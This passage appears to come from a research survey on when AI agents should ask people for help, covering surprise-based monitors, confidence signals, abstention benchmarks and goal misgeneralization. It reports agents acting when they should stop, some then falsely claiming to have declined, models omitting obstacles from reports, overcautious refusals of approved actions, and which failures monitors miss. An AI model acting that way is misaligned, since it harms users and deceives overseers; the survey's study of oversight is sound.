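Under the 7 percent rule, when an agent's error probability is just above the threshold, about 93 percent of its questions concern decisions it would have gotten right. Each is worth asking if the clerk's error rate stays at 5 percent, but together they may make the clerk less attentive and raise that rate. An owner should include this in the cost of asking and set the threshold somewhat higher.

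People can also rely too much on the machine's suggestion. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms while showing them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent.

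A clerk who sees "Pay $1,340?" may approve it for the same reason. If the clerk never overturns a correct decision but catches only one in five of the agent's mistakes, a question that costs 2 is worth asking only when the agent has a more than 10 percent chance of being wrong. The agent could instead ask the clerk what the invoice should come to before showing its own proposal. That takes more of the clerk's time but makes the clerk's judgment more independent.

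### A robot that learns when to ask

The rule for a helper who can make mistakes compares how well the agent and the person would do. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to consider both. A remote operator watches the robot explore unknown terrain and can help by marking a point on the map for it to drive to.

The robot's program learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and after getting help. These predictions influence requests only indirectly, by shaping the program's internal representation of the situation, which it uses to estimate the long-term value of asking or carrying on. Jiang and colleagues trained the program on records of 134 simulated missions, rewarding it for exploring new ground and for requests that led to progress.

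They compared this learned policy with three other methods:

- a fixed rule that asks when the robot has moved less than 4 centimeters in 12 seconds or has explored nothing new for 10 seconds
- a score rule that asks when predicted progress alone is below 0.2 and the predicted benefit of help is above 0.2, both on a scale from 0 to 1
- LinUCB, a standard method that learns which action pays best in a given context but doesn't plan ahead

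In simulation, they modeled expert and novice operators on data from 27 people. The simulated operators always answered immediately.

| Method | Area explored, expert help | Area explored, novice help | Recovery time, expert help | Recovery time, novice help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 199 m² | 190 m² | 71 s | 101 s |
| Score rule | 219 m² | 205 m² | 44 s | 64 s |
| LinUCB | 224 m² | 206 m² | 39 s | 57 s |
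| Learned policy | 232 m² | 217 m² | 29 s | 41 s |

The learned policy did best, but with expert help, LinUCB achieved most of the same improvement in explored area over the fixed rule. After some requests, the robot might have freed itself without help. To check this, the researchers replayed 40 moments with and without an intervention. The robot explored 7.7 square meters more on average with the intervention.

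Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors in three 10-minute sessions, each with a different kind of alert. They also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected, so they couldn't watch it all the time.

| | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Requests per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests that led to help and progress | None | 47% | 63% |
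| Recovery time | Not measured | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload rating (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy asked less often, and more of its requests were useful. Workload was highest when the robot never asked, because people had to keep checking on it, so well-timed requests can also save attention. The difference in recovery time could have been due to chance, and participants didn't detectably trust the learned policy more or find its alerts more useful. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people found the fixed rule easy to understand because it responded to visible signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping.

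Most participants were novices, and the researchers didn't test the score rule or LinUCB with real people, so the outdoor results show only that the learned policy beats a simple rule. Mistakes also had limited consequences in this task, since a stuck robot could usually wait for help and a poor request wasted time rather than causing an irreversible loss.

The robot also had plenty to learn from, because the explored area showed within seconds whether help had worked. An invoice agent could similarly learn which routine questions are worth the clerk's time. It couldn't learn this way about a fraud that happens once a year, so the owner would have to set the threshold for asking about it based on the costs.

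## Tests on language-model agents

A robot's planned movements are lists of numbers, so a monitor can measure how far one plan is from the next. Language-model agents work mostly in text. At each step the model writes an action, usually a call to a tool such as a payment system or a web browser, and then reads what the tool returns. Unlike the invoice agent, which predicts an amount, the model doesn't state a prediction of the tool's reply, so researchers need another way to score surprise.

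### Four signals and what they require

| Signal | What it measures | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How unlikely the model's own output was | Access to the probabilities, but no extra computing |
| Disagreement between samples | How much repeated runs of the same task differ | Several extra runs, in a place where they can do no harm |
| Distance from normal runs | How unlike earlier steps or inputs a new one is | Recordings of normal runs, and in some versions the model's internal activity |
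| Stated confidence | The chance of success that the model reports | One extra question to the model |

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Suppose it writes a payment command in three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. The whole command has a probability of 0.68 and a Shannon surprise of 0.38 nats. This score measures only how much probability the model gave to its own words, not whether events contradicted a prediction, and the alternatives may have differed only in phrasing.

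Disagreement between samples is hard to use on real tasks. An owner can't have the agent pay a real invoice four times to see whether its actions differ, so the extra runs need a copy of the system with simulated payments.

### How well the signals predict failure

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared every signal in the table except distance from normal runs. They tested five models on 478 tasks that required tools, many of which involved a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. For the signals based on disagreement, they ran each task three more times. Their main measure, called the ranking score below, is the chance that a successful run gets a higher confidence score than a failed one. Random guessing would give a ranking score of 50 percent.

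| Signal | Average ranking score |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs use the same actions | 70.5% |
| The model's assessment of its own run | 69.1% |
| A second model judges that repeated runs reach the same outcome | 68.6% |
| Token probabilities | 62.8% |
| Repeated runs end with consistent messages | 60.3% |

These averages overstate how well the signals would work in practice, because the table uses whichever version of each signal did best for each model and set of tasks, and an owner wouldn't know in advance which version that was. The choice of version matters most for token probabilities, because someone has to decide how to combine the scores from many steps. For one model on the phone-company tasks, averaging over all steps gave a ranking score of 73 percent, while using only the first step gave 23 percent, meaning that failed runs usually looked more confident than successful ones.

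Agreement between runs is a poor sign of success for an agent that usually fails, because its runs mostly agree on failure. GPT-4o mini succeeded on only 11 percent of the phone-company tasks, and ranking its runs by agreement on the outcome did worse than chance, at 34 percent.

Bouchard and Chauhan also computed all these scores after the runs had ended, when it was too late to defer. In a smaller test, they froze a run partway through and resampled only the next action, which is closer to what an alarm would have to do. The best ranking score in that test was 59 percent.

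*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in late steps.

They also explain why good calibration on single steps doesn't ensure good calibration over whole runs. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, reports 90 percent confidence in each, and is right about each 90 percent of the time. It gets all ten right in only 35 percent of runs if its mistakes are independent, but in 90 percent if they always occur together, even though its confidence scores for the steps are the same in both cases.

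One remedy is to train a simple, separate model on complete runs to estimate the probability of success. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained one on 48 features of the token probabilities, such as how they changed from step to step. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the average gap between confidence and actual success fell from 45 percentage points with stated confidence to 10 with the trained model's estimates. The ranking score rose from 59 to 71 percent.

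On HLE, a still harder exam, the gap fell from 66 points to 3, but the ranking score rose only from 61 to 64 percent. The new score therefore gave a much better estimate of how often the agent would fail, but was hardly better at identifying which runs would fail, which is what an owner needs to know when deciding whether to stop the agent. The method also requires runs that someone has already marked as successes or failures.

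### Agents that operate screens

Some agents use a phone or computer by looking at the screen and tapping or typing. In *GEM*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) wanted these agents to notice out-of-distribution instructions, such as a request to use a function the phone doesn't have. Uncertainty about the output helped little. Two measures based on token probabilities had ranking scores of 67 percent on phones and about 57 percent on computers and in web browsers.

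GEM measures how far the model's internal representation of the screen and instruction is from the center of the training data. The distances for familiar inputs form clusters, and the agent treats a new input as unfamiliar if its distance is too many standard deviations from every cluster. Accuracy was between 90 and 100 percent on eight datasets.

Those results probably overstate how well GEM would work in practice. The unfamiliar examples came from other datasets, which can differ from the training data in ways unrelated to difficulty. With some underlying models, accuracy on phones was only about 30 percent. Wu and colleagues also noticed that agents tended to succeed more often on inputs further from the center, so distance did not measure task difficulty. Still, passing unfamiliar inputs to another model in the cloud raised the success rate per step by 9.4 percent.

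An alarm based on distance doesn't tell the person what is wrong. In *VeriOS*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained agents to recognize four kinds of trouble and ask a specific question about each: a fault such as a lost connection, a sensitive action, missing information, or several plausible choices. Without this training, existing agents identified the type of situation correctly 47 to 61 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent for always answering "normal". The trained agent scored 80 percent.

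A correct answer helps an agent only if the agent can use it. When the researchers gave untrained agents correct questions and answers, the smaller models did worse on ordinary screens, with one falling from 38 to 30 percent. The largest VeriOS agent completed 74 percent of steps correctly overall, compared with 54 percent for the best untrained agent. The two did about equally well on ordinary screens.

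### A monitor that adds up surprise

The closest relative of the invoice agent's alarm is a monitor that Dubey (2026) describes in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*. It watches an agent from outside and learns only from healthy runs, so nobody has to collect examples of failure. The work is a single-author preprint, but Dubey has released the code and the recorded runs. The monitor does the following at each step:

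1. It turns the step into 43 or more numbers. These describe the text, the token probabilities and the action, including which tool the agent called, how long the step took and whether there was an error.
2. A small neural network, fitted to healthy runs, predicts the same numbers for the next step.
3. When that step arrives, the monitor divides each prediction error by its usual size and squares it. The largest result, averaged over several such networks, is the surprise score.
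4. A CUSUM adds up unusually high scores over time, with separate totals for text, token probabilities and actions.
5. The alarm sounds if any total passes a threshold, which comes from the highest totals in healthy runs.

The work takes less than a millisecond per step. Having a second language model judge every step can cost more than running the agent.

Dubey collected 2,823 runs using three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. (The paper is inconsistent about how many involved live agents with real tools, giving 770 in one place and all of them in another.) In many runs Dubey introduced a fault partway through. The detection rates varied widely among nine collections of runs:

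| Fault | Share of cases caught |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| One tool error leads to another | 17–100% |
| The agent abruptly switches to another goal | 66–86% in four of five collections |
| A tool returns garbled data | 5–50% |
| A search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor is good at catching changes in the agent's behavior. For example, a loop differs from a healthy run and continues, so the evidence builds up. But a wrong document may not change how the agent behaves. Adding nine measurements of the content, such as how well a search result matched the query, raised detection of corrupted content from 28 to 59 percent.

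Adding up surprise helped more when the agent kept going longer after a fault began. In runs that lasted at least nine more steps, the monitor caught 40 percentage points more failures than a simple measure of distance from normal steps. In runs that lasted three more steps or fewer, the advantage was 9 points. Dubey also tried the monitor on 1,882 runs that other researchers had collected, where most failures ended within three steps. Its ranking score was 75 percent, but at a threshold meant to give a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it caught only 5 percent of failures.

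A monitor calibrated on one model failed on another. Dubey calibrated it on a Qwen model and then used it on a Llama model doing the same tasks with the same tools. The ranking score was 53 percent, and the alarm sounded on 75 percent of healthy runs. After recalibration on Llama's healthy runs, the ranking score rose to 88.5 percent. If a provider replaces the underlying model, the agent's owner would therefore have to collect healthy runs from the new model before trusting the alarm.

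The token probabilities were unnecessary. When Dubey removed them, the ranking score changed by 0.000 on average. The useful surprise came from the agent's actions and the tools' replies, which an owner can record with any model.

Dubey also looked at failures that happened without interference. Of 30 runs with more random output than usual, 11 failed. In seven of these, the agent stopped without finishing. In three it made up a count, and the monitor caught only one. Across all 11 failures, the monitor's ranking score was below 50 percent, so failed runs tended to look more normal than successful ones. An invented number doesn't change the sequence of steps. For example, an invoice agent that reads $1,400 and reports $1,000 calls the same tools in the same order as one that reports the right amount.

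### Checks that caught more failures

For these failures, Dubey wrote ordinary programs with no surprise score. One recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the figures its tools returned. Another confirms that the agent made every tool call the task requires. Dubey compared these checks with the monitor on the same runs:

| | Failures caught | False alarms on correct runs |
|---|---|---|
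| Surprise monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |
| Recalculating the total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculating and checking required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in this set, which gave the checks an advantage. On 120 later runs with new tasks and unchanged checks, they caught 93 percent of failures. Across both sets, they raised no false alarms on 127 correct runs, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2 percent.

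The tasks had totals that a program could recalculate and steps that someone could list in advance, so the comparison doesn't show that checks are better for all work. There is much less to check when an agent drafts a contract or investigates a complaint. Both methods also miss a plausible but wrong figure that comes from the tool itself, because the agent's total agrees with its source.

The checks also identify the problem. Dubey returned 55 failed runs to an earlier step and had the agent try again. Retrying alone fixed 16 percent of them, while telling the agent which check had failed fixed 45 percent and raised success over all 120 runs from 52 to 73 percent. An agent or a clerk would learn much less about the problem from a surprise score of 8.

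### Whether agents stop without being told

An agent might not need a separate alarm if the language model itself recognized when to stop. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair had an original task and a copy with one change that made it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that disagreed. An agent passed only if it did the original task and declined or asked a question on the changed one. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random whether to act can't average more than 25 percent.

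Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4 percent. The average was 46 percent. Models acted correctly on 81 percent of the tasks they should have done but stopped on only 59 percent of those where they should have stopped. A model that could complete the first task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop on the second.

The failures differ in how much harm they could do:

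| What the agent did when it should have stopped | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and declined or asked a question | 59.9% |
| Held back without clearly declining or asking | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have declined | 2.6% |

The last row covers 115 runs. In one task, seven models left a customer without a flight by canceling the original one before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Models were also no more likely to stop when a task would change something than when it only required a report.

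In some tasks, the problem became apparent only while the agent was working. In 74 percent of the failures on those tasks, the agent had read the warning sign in a tool's reply and carried on. A better surprise score wouldn't be enough to fix this, because nothing made the agent stop. An owner who relies on an alarm should have a separate program block the agent's next action when the alarm sounds.

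Models also differ greatly in how sure they need to be before acting. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions to make, such as whether to approve a loan, along with a rule of thumb and its accuracy. They estimated how accurate the rule would have to be for each model to pass half its decisions to a person. This threshold was 53 percent for GPT-5 mini and 91 percent for GPT-5 nano, a smaller model from the same family. For two models it was above 100 percent, so they would hand most decisions to a person even if the rule were always right.

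Under Chow's rule, if a mistake is four times as bad as asking, a model should ask when its accuracy is below 75 percent. A small Qwen model given only its accuracy chose correctly between acting and asking 62 percent of the time. Telling it how much worse a mistake was than asking, or letting it reason at length, made almost no difference, but doing both raised the figure to 79 percent. The same combination raised GPT-5 mini's figure from 65 to 87 percent.

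Training the Qwen model to write out the cost calculation raised its score to nearly 100 percent, even on a type of decision it hadn't trained on. When the researchers left out the accuracy figure that the calculation needs, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84 percent. Without outside information, most models were overconfident. This happened in 66 percent of the combinations of model and situation that the researchers examined.

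Software projects are full of details that nobody wrote down, so they are a good test of whether agents ask for help. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks with important information missing, along with a way to ask for it. In the team's earlier tests, agents with all the information had solved 80 to 90 percent of tasks within three tries. With information missing, OpenAI's Codex solved 7 percent and Anthropic's Claude Code 3 percent on their standard settings, and both asked few questions.

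Customized instructions and a new tool for asking raised these figures to 53 and 15 percent. Codex asked almost ten times as many questions when told that it would fail if it didn't ask, while Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring missing details from existing code. All the agents still missed many gaps in their information, so an owner can't assume an agent has everything it needs just because it asks nothing.

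There is less evidence on newer models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model asks focused questions and waits for a person's input on consequential decisions, but a developer's description is weaker evidence than a test with paired tasks. Its successors appear to have a related fault. In two tests reported in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

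*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers of the same models complained of unproductive loops and of tasks that ended too soon. OpenAI believes some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements. If the complaints are accurate, an outside monitor would still help with the loops, and a check for unfinished work would help with the tasks that ended too soon.

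### Stopping when a condition is unmet

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose a rival to surprise, which they call informed abstention. Before each tool call, a program outside the language model checks whether the conditions for that action hold. It doesn't measure how confident or surprised the agent is. It looks for three kinds of gap:

- A required detail is missing. If a manager asks for "a bonus for Sarah", the program has the agent ask which Sarah, how much and why.
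- The agent can't confirm something the action depends on, such as whether the previous step worked. The agent makes a limited attempt to check and hands the case to a person if that fails.
- Nobody has approved an action that has serious consequences. The agent states exactly what it is about to do and waits for approval.

They tested this on seven models in 144 simulated situations involving staff records and computer systems. In 120 of these, one condition was unmet. In the other 24, the agent had everything it needed. The table gives the share of unsafe actions stopped, followed by the share of safe tasks completed, for four of the models:

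| Model | No policy | Policy in the instructions | Program checks each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

Written instructions to be careful made GPT-4o refuse nearly everything, including actions the user had explicitly approved. The outside program stopped more unsafe actions with every model, and for most models it also let more safe tasks through. It seems to have missed roughly 10 percent of unsafe cases, but some of these were harmless because the agent declined on its own and never called the tool.

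However, the test favors the design, because Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian built the situations around the same three gaps that the program looks for. The results don't show how the program handles other kinds of problems. There were also only 24 safe tasks, so each one moves the completion rate by about 4 points.

The two designs stop different invoices. A rule that a person must approve any change of bank account catches the case that a surprise score based on amounts misses. But a $4,000 bill meets all the conditions if it comes from the usual account, has every field filled in, and is from a supplier the owner has already approved payments to. The agent would then pay it, even if a surprise score of 30 standard deviations would have stopped it.

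The owner could add a rule about large amounts, but only after thinking of the problem. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian acknowledge that writing conditions for hundreds of tools would be a heavy burden and would need people with the authority to set policy. A surprise score needs recordings of normal work instead of a list of conditions, and Dubey's results suggest that the owner must make new recordings whenever the model changes. Some conditions are also hard to write as rules. In AgentAbstain, models did worst when two sources of evidence disagreed, passing 28 percent of those pairs, and a program can't check for a contradiction unless someone has specified which records should match.

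For actions with known requirements, explicit conditions are the better first safeguard. They apply however confident the model is, well-written ones cause few needless questions, and the clerk can see from them what to check. Surprise is more useful as a second alarm, for loops, sudden changes of behavior and strange amounts that no rule covers. Because it doesn't have to catch every missing approval or blank field, its owner can set a higher threshold and send the clerk fewer false alarms.

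## Danger without surprise and surprise without danger

Surprise-driven deference assumes that unfamiliar situations raise the surprise score and that an agent is likely to err where the score is high. Both assumptions can fail even when no fraudster is involved. One example is the agent that invents a figure while making all its usual tool calls. In other cases the input itself is strange but the score stays low, and in many the score is high but nothing is wrong.

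### House numbers that looked too normal

A generative image model learns a probability distribution over images, so it can compute the Shannon surprise of any image. In 2019 researchers reported that one such model, Glow, failed badly at recognizing unfamiliar images. After training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, Glow gave higher probability density to the photographed house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10's own images.

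*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) cites the original averages of 3.46 bits per number in the image for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for SVHN. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the average Shannon surprise was about 10,600 bits for the familiar photographs and 7,300 bits for the pictures of house numbers. An alarm for high surprise would have stopped the familiar photographs and let the house numbers through. Dauncey and colleagues found the same problem in diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator.

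Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose an explanation that also works for invoices. Suppose the agent scores invoices in batches of 100, and the most likely amount for each invoice is $1,000. The batch with the highest probability density is then one in which every invoice is exactly $1,000. Real batches almost never look like that, because their amounts vary. A real batch has a total Shannon surprise of about 142 nats, give or take 7, compared with 92 for the batch of identical invoices.

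The typical set is the region where nearly all real samples fall. With many dimensions, it can lie far from the point of highest density. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of a model trained on pictures of clothing that assigned its highest density to an all-black image but never generated one.

Their remedy is to raise an alert when surprise is unusually low as well as when it is high. The uniform batch is 7 standard deviations below the normal score, so this test catches it. But the test misses any strange input with an ordinary score. A batch with 99 invoices for exactly $1,000 and one for $2,000 also scores 142 nats, so it passes.

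Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, offer another explanation, that these models give high density to any simple image. They started with images of noise and averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single color. The density rose at every step. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between density and compressed file size was also stronger than −0.9. An ordinary file compressor would have detected unfamiliar images about as well as the model did.

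They therefore subtract the compressed size, in bits, from the Shannon surprise. A compressor implicitly assigns probabilities to images, with shorter files corresponding to higher probabilities. The corrected score is thus the logarithm of a Bayes Factor surprise, with the compressor supplying the reset prior. An image of a house number no longer gets a low score just for being simple, because its compressed size is also small and less is subtracted.

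The table compares several scores using a ranking score, the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a familiar one. Guessing gives 50 percent. CIFAR-100 contains photographs much like those in CIFAR-10, but of other things. The second and fourth rows come from *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026), and the other two from Serrà and colleagues. The underlying models differ, so small gaps mean little.

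| Score, for a model trained on CIFAR-10 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon surprise | 8% | 58% |
| Typicality test | 87% | 55% |
| Shannon surprise minus compressed size | 95% | 74% |
| Ratio to a model of image backgrounds | 6% | 52% |

The repairs mostly solve the house-number problem but help much less with images that resemble the familiar ones. The last row also uses a ratio of two probabilities, and it fails completely. Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that such ratios are the principled way to detect unfamiliar data, not just a fix. But how well a ratio works depends on the alternative it uses, and someone has to choose that alternative before seeing what goes wrong.

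Another weakness of density is that it depends on the format of the data, so the invoice agent's scores changed when its owner switched from dollars to cents. That switch moves every score by the same amount, but other changes of format move some scores more than others. Dauncey and colleagues calculated what happens when a model describes colors by hue, saturation and brightness instead of red, green and blue. Across 20 photographs, the scores moved by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per number. The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN was only 1.07, so the choice of color format can decide which images set off the alarm. They propose measuring how strongly an image would change the model if the model learned from it, which doesn't depend on the format. This worked better than the typicality test for most of the models and collections they tried.

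### The charge that detectors answer the wrong questions

Many detectors rely on a classifier, a network trained to sort inputs into known classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no adjustment can make this approach reliable. A network that learns to tell cars from trucks doesn't need to learn what a dog looks like. If a dog happens to share the features that distinguish trucks from cars, the network will confidently classify it as a truck.

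Feature-based detectors check whether an input's internal features are far from those of the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the detector's ranking score was 54 percent. When useful features did exist, the detector had no way to identify them. Using the unfamiliar images to pick the best features raised the ranking score by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best features for one collection of unfamiliar images did worse on others.

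Other detectors measure whether the network is unsure which label to give. Li and colleagues call these logit-based, after the raw scores that a network turns into label probabilities. A photograph of a desk may contain several known objects, so the network is rightly unsure of the label even though the picture is familiar. It may also confidently label a striped pattern that belongs to none of the known classes. Across 14 networks and three collections of unfamiliar images, Li and colleagues set the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar images passed as familiar. With the simplest score, the probability of the top label, 66.5 percent of the unfamiliar images passed too.

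The usual fixes had limited success. Combining the two kinds of score helped on some collections and not others. Adding an "other" class worked only for things similar to the examples in it. A network trained on cups and skyscrapers as "other" recognized bottles and cans as "other" but missed hamsters and mice. Detection improved slowly with larger networks, and on the hardest collection, any possible detector using even the largest network's features would have an error rate above 5 percent.

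The criticism also applies to generative models. Deciding whether an input is unfamiliar requires comparing how likely it is under the old and new distributions, and a model of the old data gives only the first likelihood. If the old invoices average $1,000 and a new supplier's average $1,200 with the same spread, the best way to tell them apart is to rank them by amount, with larger invoices more likely to be from the new supplier. An alarm based on distance from $1,000 would also stop a $700 invoice, which is less likely than a $1,000 invoice to come from the new supplier.

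The best reply is that modern networks learn much more than a few labels. Barkley and colleagues used DINOv3, a large vision network trained on unlabeled images, and measured how far each new image's features were from the average for CIFAR-10. The ranking score was 98 percent for house numbers and 97 percent for CIFAR-100. When the familiar images came from 200 other classes instead, the scores on two harder collections were 87 and 91 percent. Scores for text improved too, rising from 79 percent with an older language model to 90 percent with a newer one on requests outside an assistant's known topics.

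Part of the apparent failure may also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) investigated a detector with a ranking score of 33 percent on a collection of scanned documents. The network had been trained on the supposedly unfamiliar class, so the detector was correct to rate it as familiar. After Balachandran removed the class and retrained the network, the score was 91 percent. But in 19 corrected tests, a simple program trained on labeled examples of the unfamiliar class still separated it better than any detector without them. The information needed to identify the class was available, but the detectors missed it, as Li and colleagues had claimed.

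The newest test also supports them. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collected 655 images that people had wrongly filed under a known class, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labeled as an electric ray. At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images, every combination of network and detector also accepted at least 51 percent of these. The images are hard by design, since people had confused them too, but they are also the kind most likely to lead an agent into a confident mistake.

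Better features therefore reduce the problem but don't remove it. An owner can't rely on an alarm's good average score on someone else's set of unfamiliar images, and should test the alarm on the specific cases that would do harm.

### Prices that creep upward

An agent that keeps learning can also lose its sense of what is normal. Suppose a supplier's average price rises by $3 with every invoice, or 0.03 standard deviations, while the invoice agent updates its estimate with a fixed learning rate of 0.1. At first the estimate falls further behind each time. But the agent corrects a tenth of its error at every step, so once it is $30 behind, the correction is $3 and keeps pace with the price. In general:

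settled error = rise per invoice / learning rate

The average error stays at 0.3 standard deviations for as long as the rise continues. A CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 subtracts 0.5 from each error, so its total tends to fall by 0.2 per invoice. A chance run of high invoices could still trigger the alarm, but relearning shrinks the errors in such a run because each high invoice raises the next prediction. With a threshold of 5, the alarm will more likely than not stay silent over 100 invoices. After those 100 invoices, the price is $300 higher, or 3 standard deviations, and the owner has paid about $15,000 more than at the old price.

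An agent that learns faster can overlook a steeper rise. With a learning rate of 0.1, the CUSUM tends to build up only if the price climbs by more than $5 per invoice, and with a rate of 0.5, only if it climbs by more than $25. An agent that lowers its learning rate as it grows more confident would do better here, because the gap between the price and its estimate would keep growing.

The more dependable remedy is a fixed reference. The agent still relearns the price to predict the next invoice, but a second CUSUM compares every invoice with the original $1,000. The error in that comparison grows by 0.03 with each invoice and passes the allowance after 17. The alarm would usually sound within 35 invoices, when the price has risen by about $100. In the tests on deployed models, the human-rated answers used to check a language-model judge were the same kind of reference.

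However, a fixed reference goes out of date. Once ordinary inflation has added $25 to the price, an agent that handles 1,000 invoices a month raises about seven alarms a month instead of one. Someone then has to approve a new reference. If the clerk approves a small increase every month, the reference still drifts, now through the clerk rather than the agent. The owner should also keep the oldest reference and limit the total rise from it. That limit can be loose, since it is only meant to make a person look at the whole change at once.

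### A wrong goal in a predictable world

An agent can predict everything correctly and still do the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In their best-known example, the CoinRun agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it ran past a misplaced coin to the right-hand wall. They consider this kind of failure more dangerous than plain incompetence because a capable agent can do more harm.

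The same failure occurred in other games. In one maze, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line, but when given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time. A third earned rewards for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

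An agent can fail in these games without anything violating its predictions about what happens next. The agent in the maze can expect to reach the corner, and it does. It fails because two goals that earned the same rewards in training call for different actions afterward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines the dangerous kind of change as one from training, where nearly all situations fit both the true goal and its stand-in, to use, where most situations distinguish them. An invoice agent might learn to pay any bill that quotes a valid order number, because every such bill in training was owed. If the business later cancels an order and a $1,000 bill for it still arrives from the right account, the bill matches the agent's predictions and the agent pays it.

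Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, examined why asking for help did so little for the CoinRun agent. They let it ask an expert for help over 1,000 levels and tried five measures of how unsure it was about its next action. All five worked better than no help, but the agent mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall without the level ending. Asking at random times worked better still, apparently because some requests came early enough.

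The researchers then tried a standard anomaly detector, first on the screen image and then on the agent's internal representation of it. Neither beat random asking. To see how much better a trigger could be, they trained two more on the test levels themselves, which a real owner couldn't do. Both did far better than the earlier methods, but they had learned different things:

| Trigger trained on the test levels | Requests when the coin was in view | Requests when it was not |
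|---|---|---|
| Uses the screen image | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
| Uses the agent's internal representation | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% |

The first asked about the coin, while the second asked near ledges, where the coin often happened to be. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin, since in training the agent could earn full rewards without noticing it. No threshold on that state could have produced a timely request for help.

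Varying the training levels helps much more. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2 percent of training levels had the coin in a random place. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them everywhere. To use either remedy, a designer must already suspect which two goals the agent might confuse.

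For language-model agents, a possible substitute is a second model that grades each step. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, cautions that the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics, where a grader can check each step separately. It finds no demonstration that such graders notice when an agent pursues the wrong objective over a long task. For example, if an agent kept paying for a canceled order, each payment would look like a correct step.

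### The noisy television

The opposite failure is best known from research on curiosity. Some agents are rewarded whenever their predictions fail, which leads them to explore things they don't yet understand. If a maze contains a television showing random pictures, such an agent may stop exploring and watch it, because it can never predict the next picture. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues built a maze with a television whose channel the agent could change, and found that the television greatly slowed the agent's progress toward the goal.

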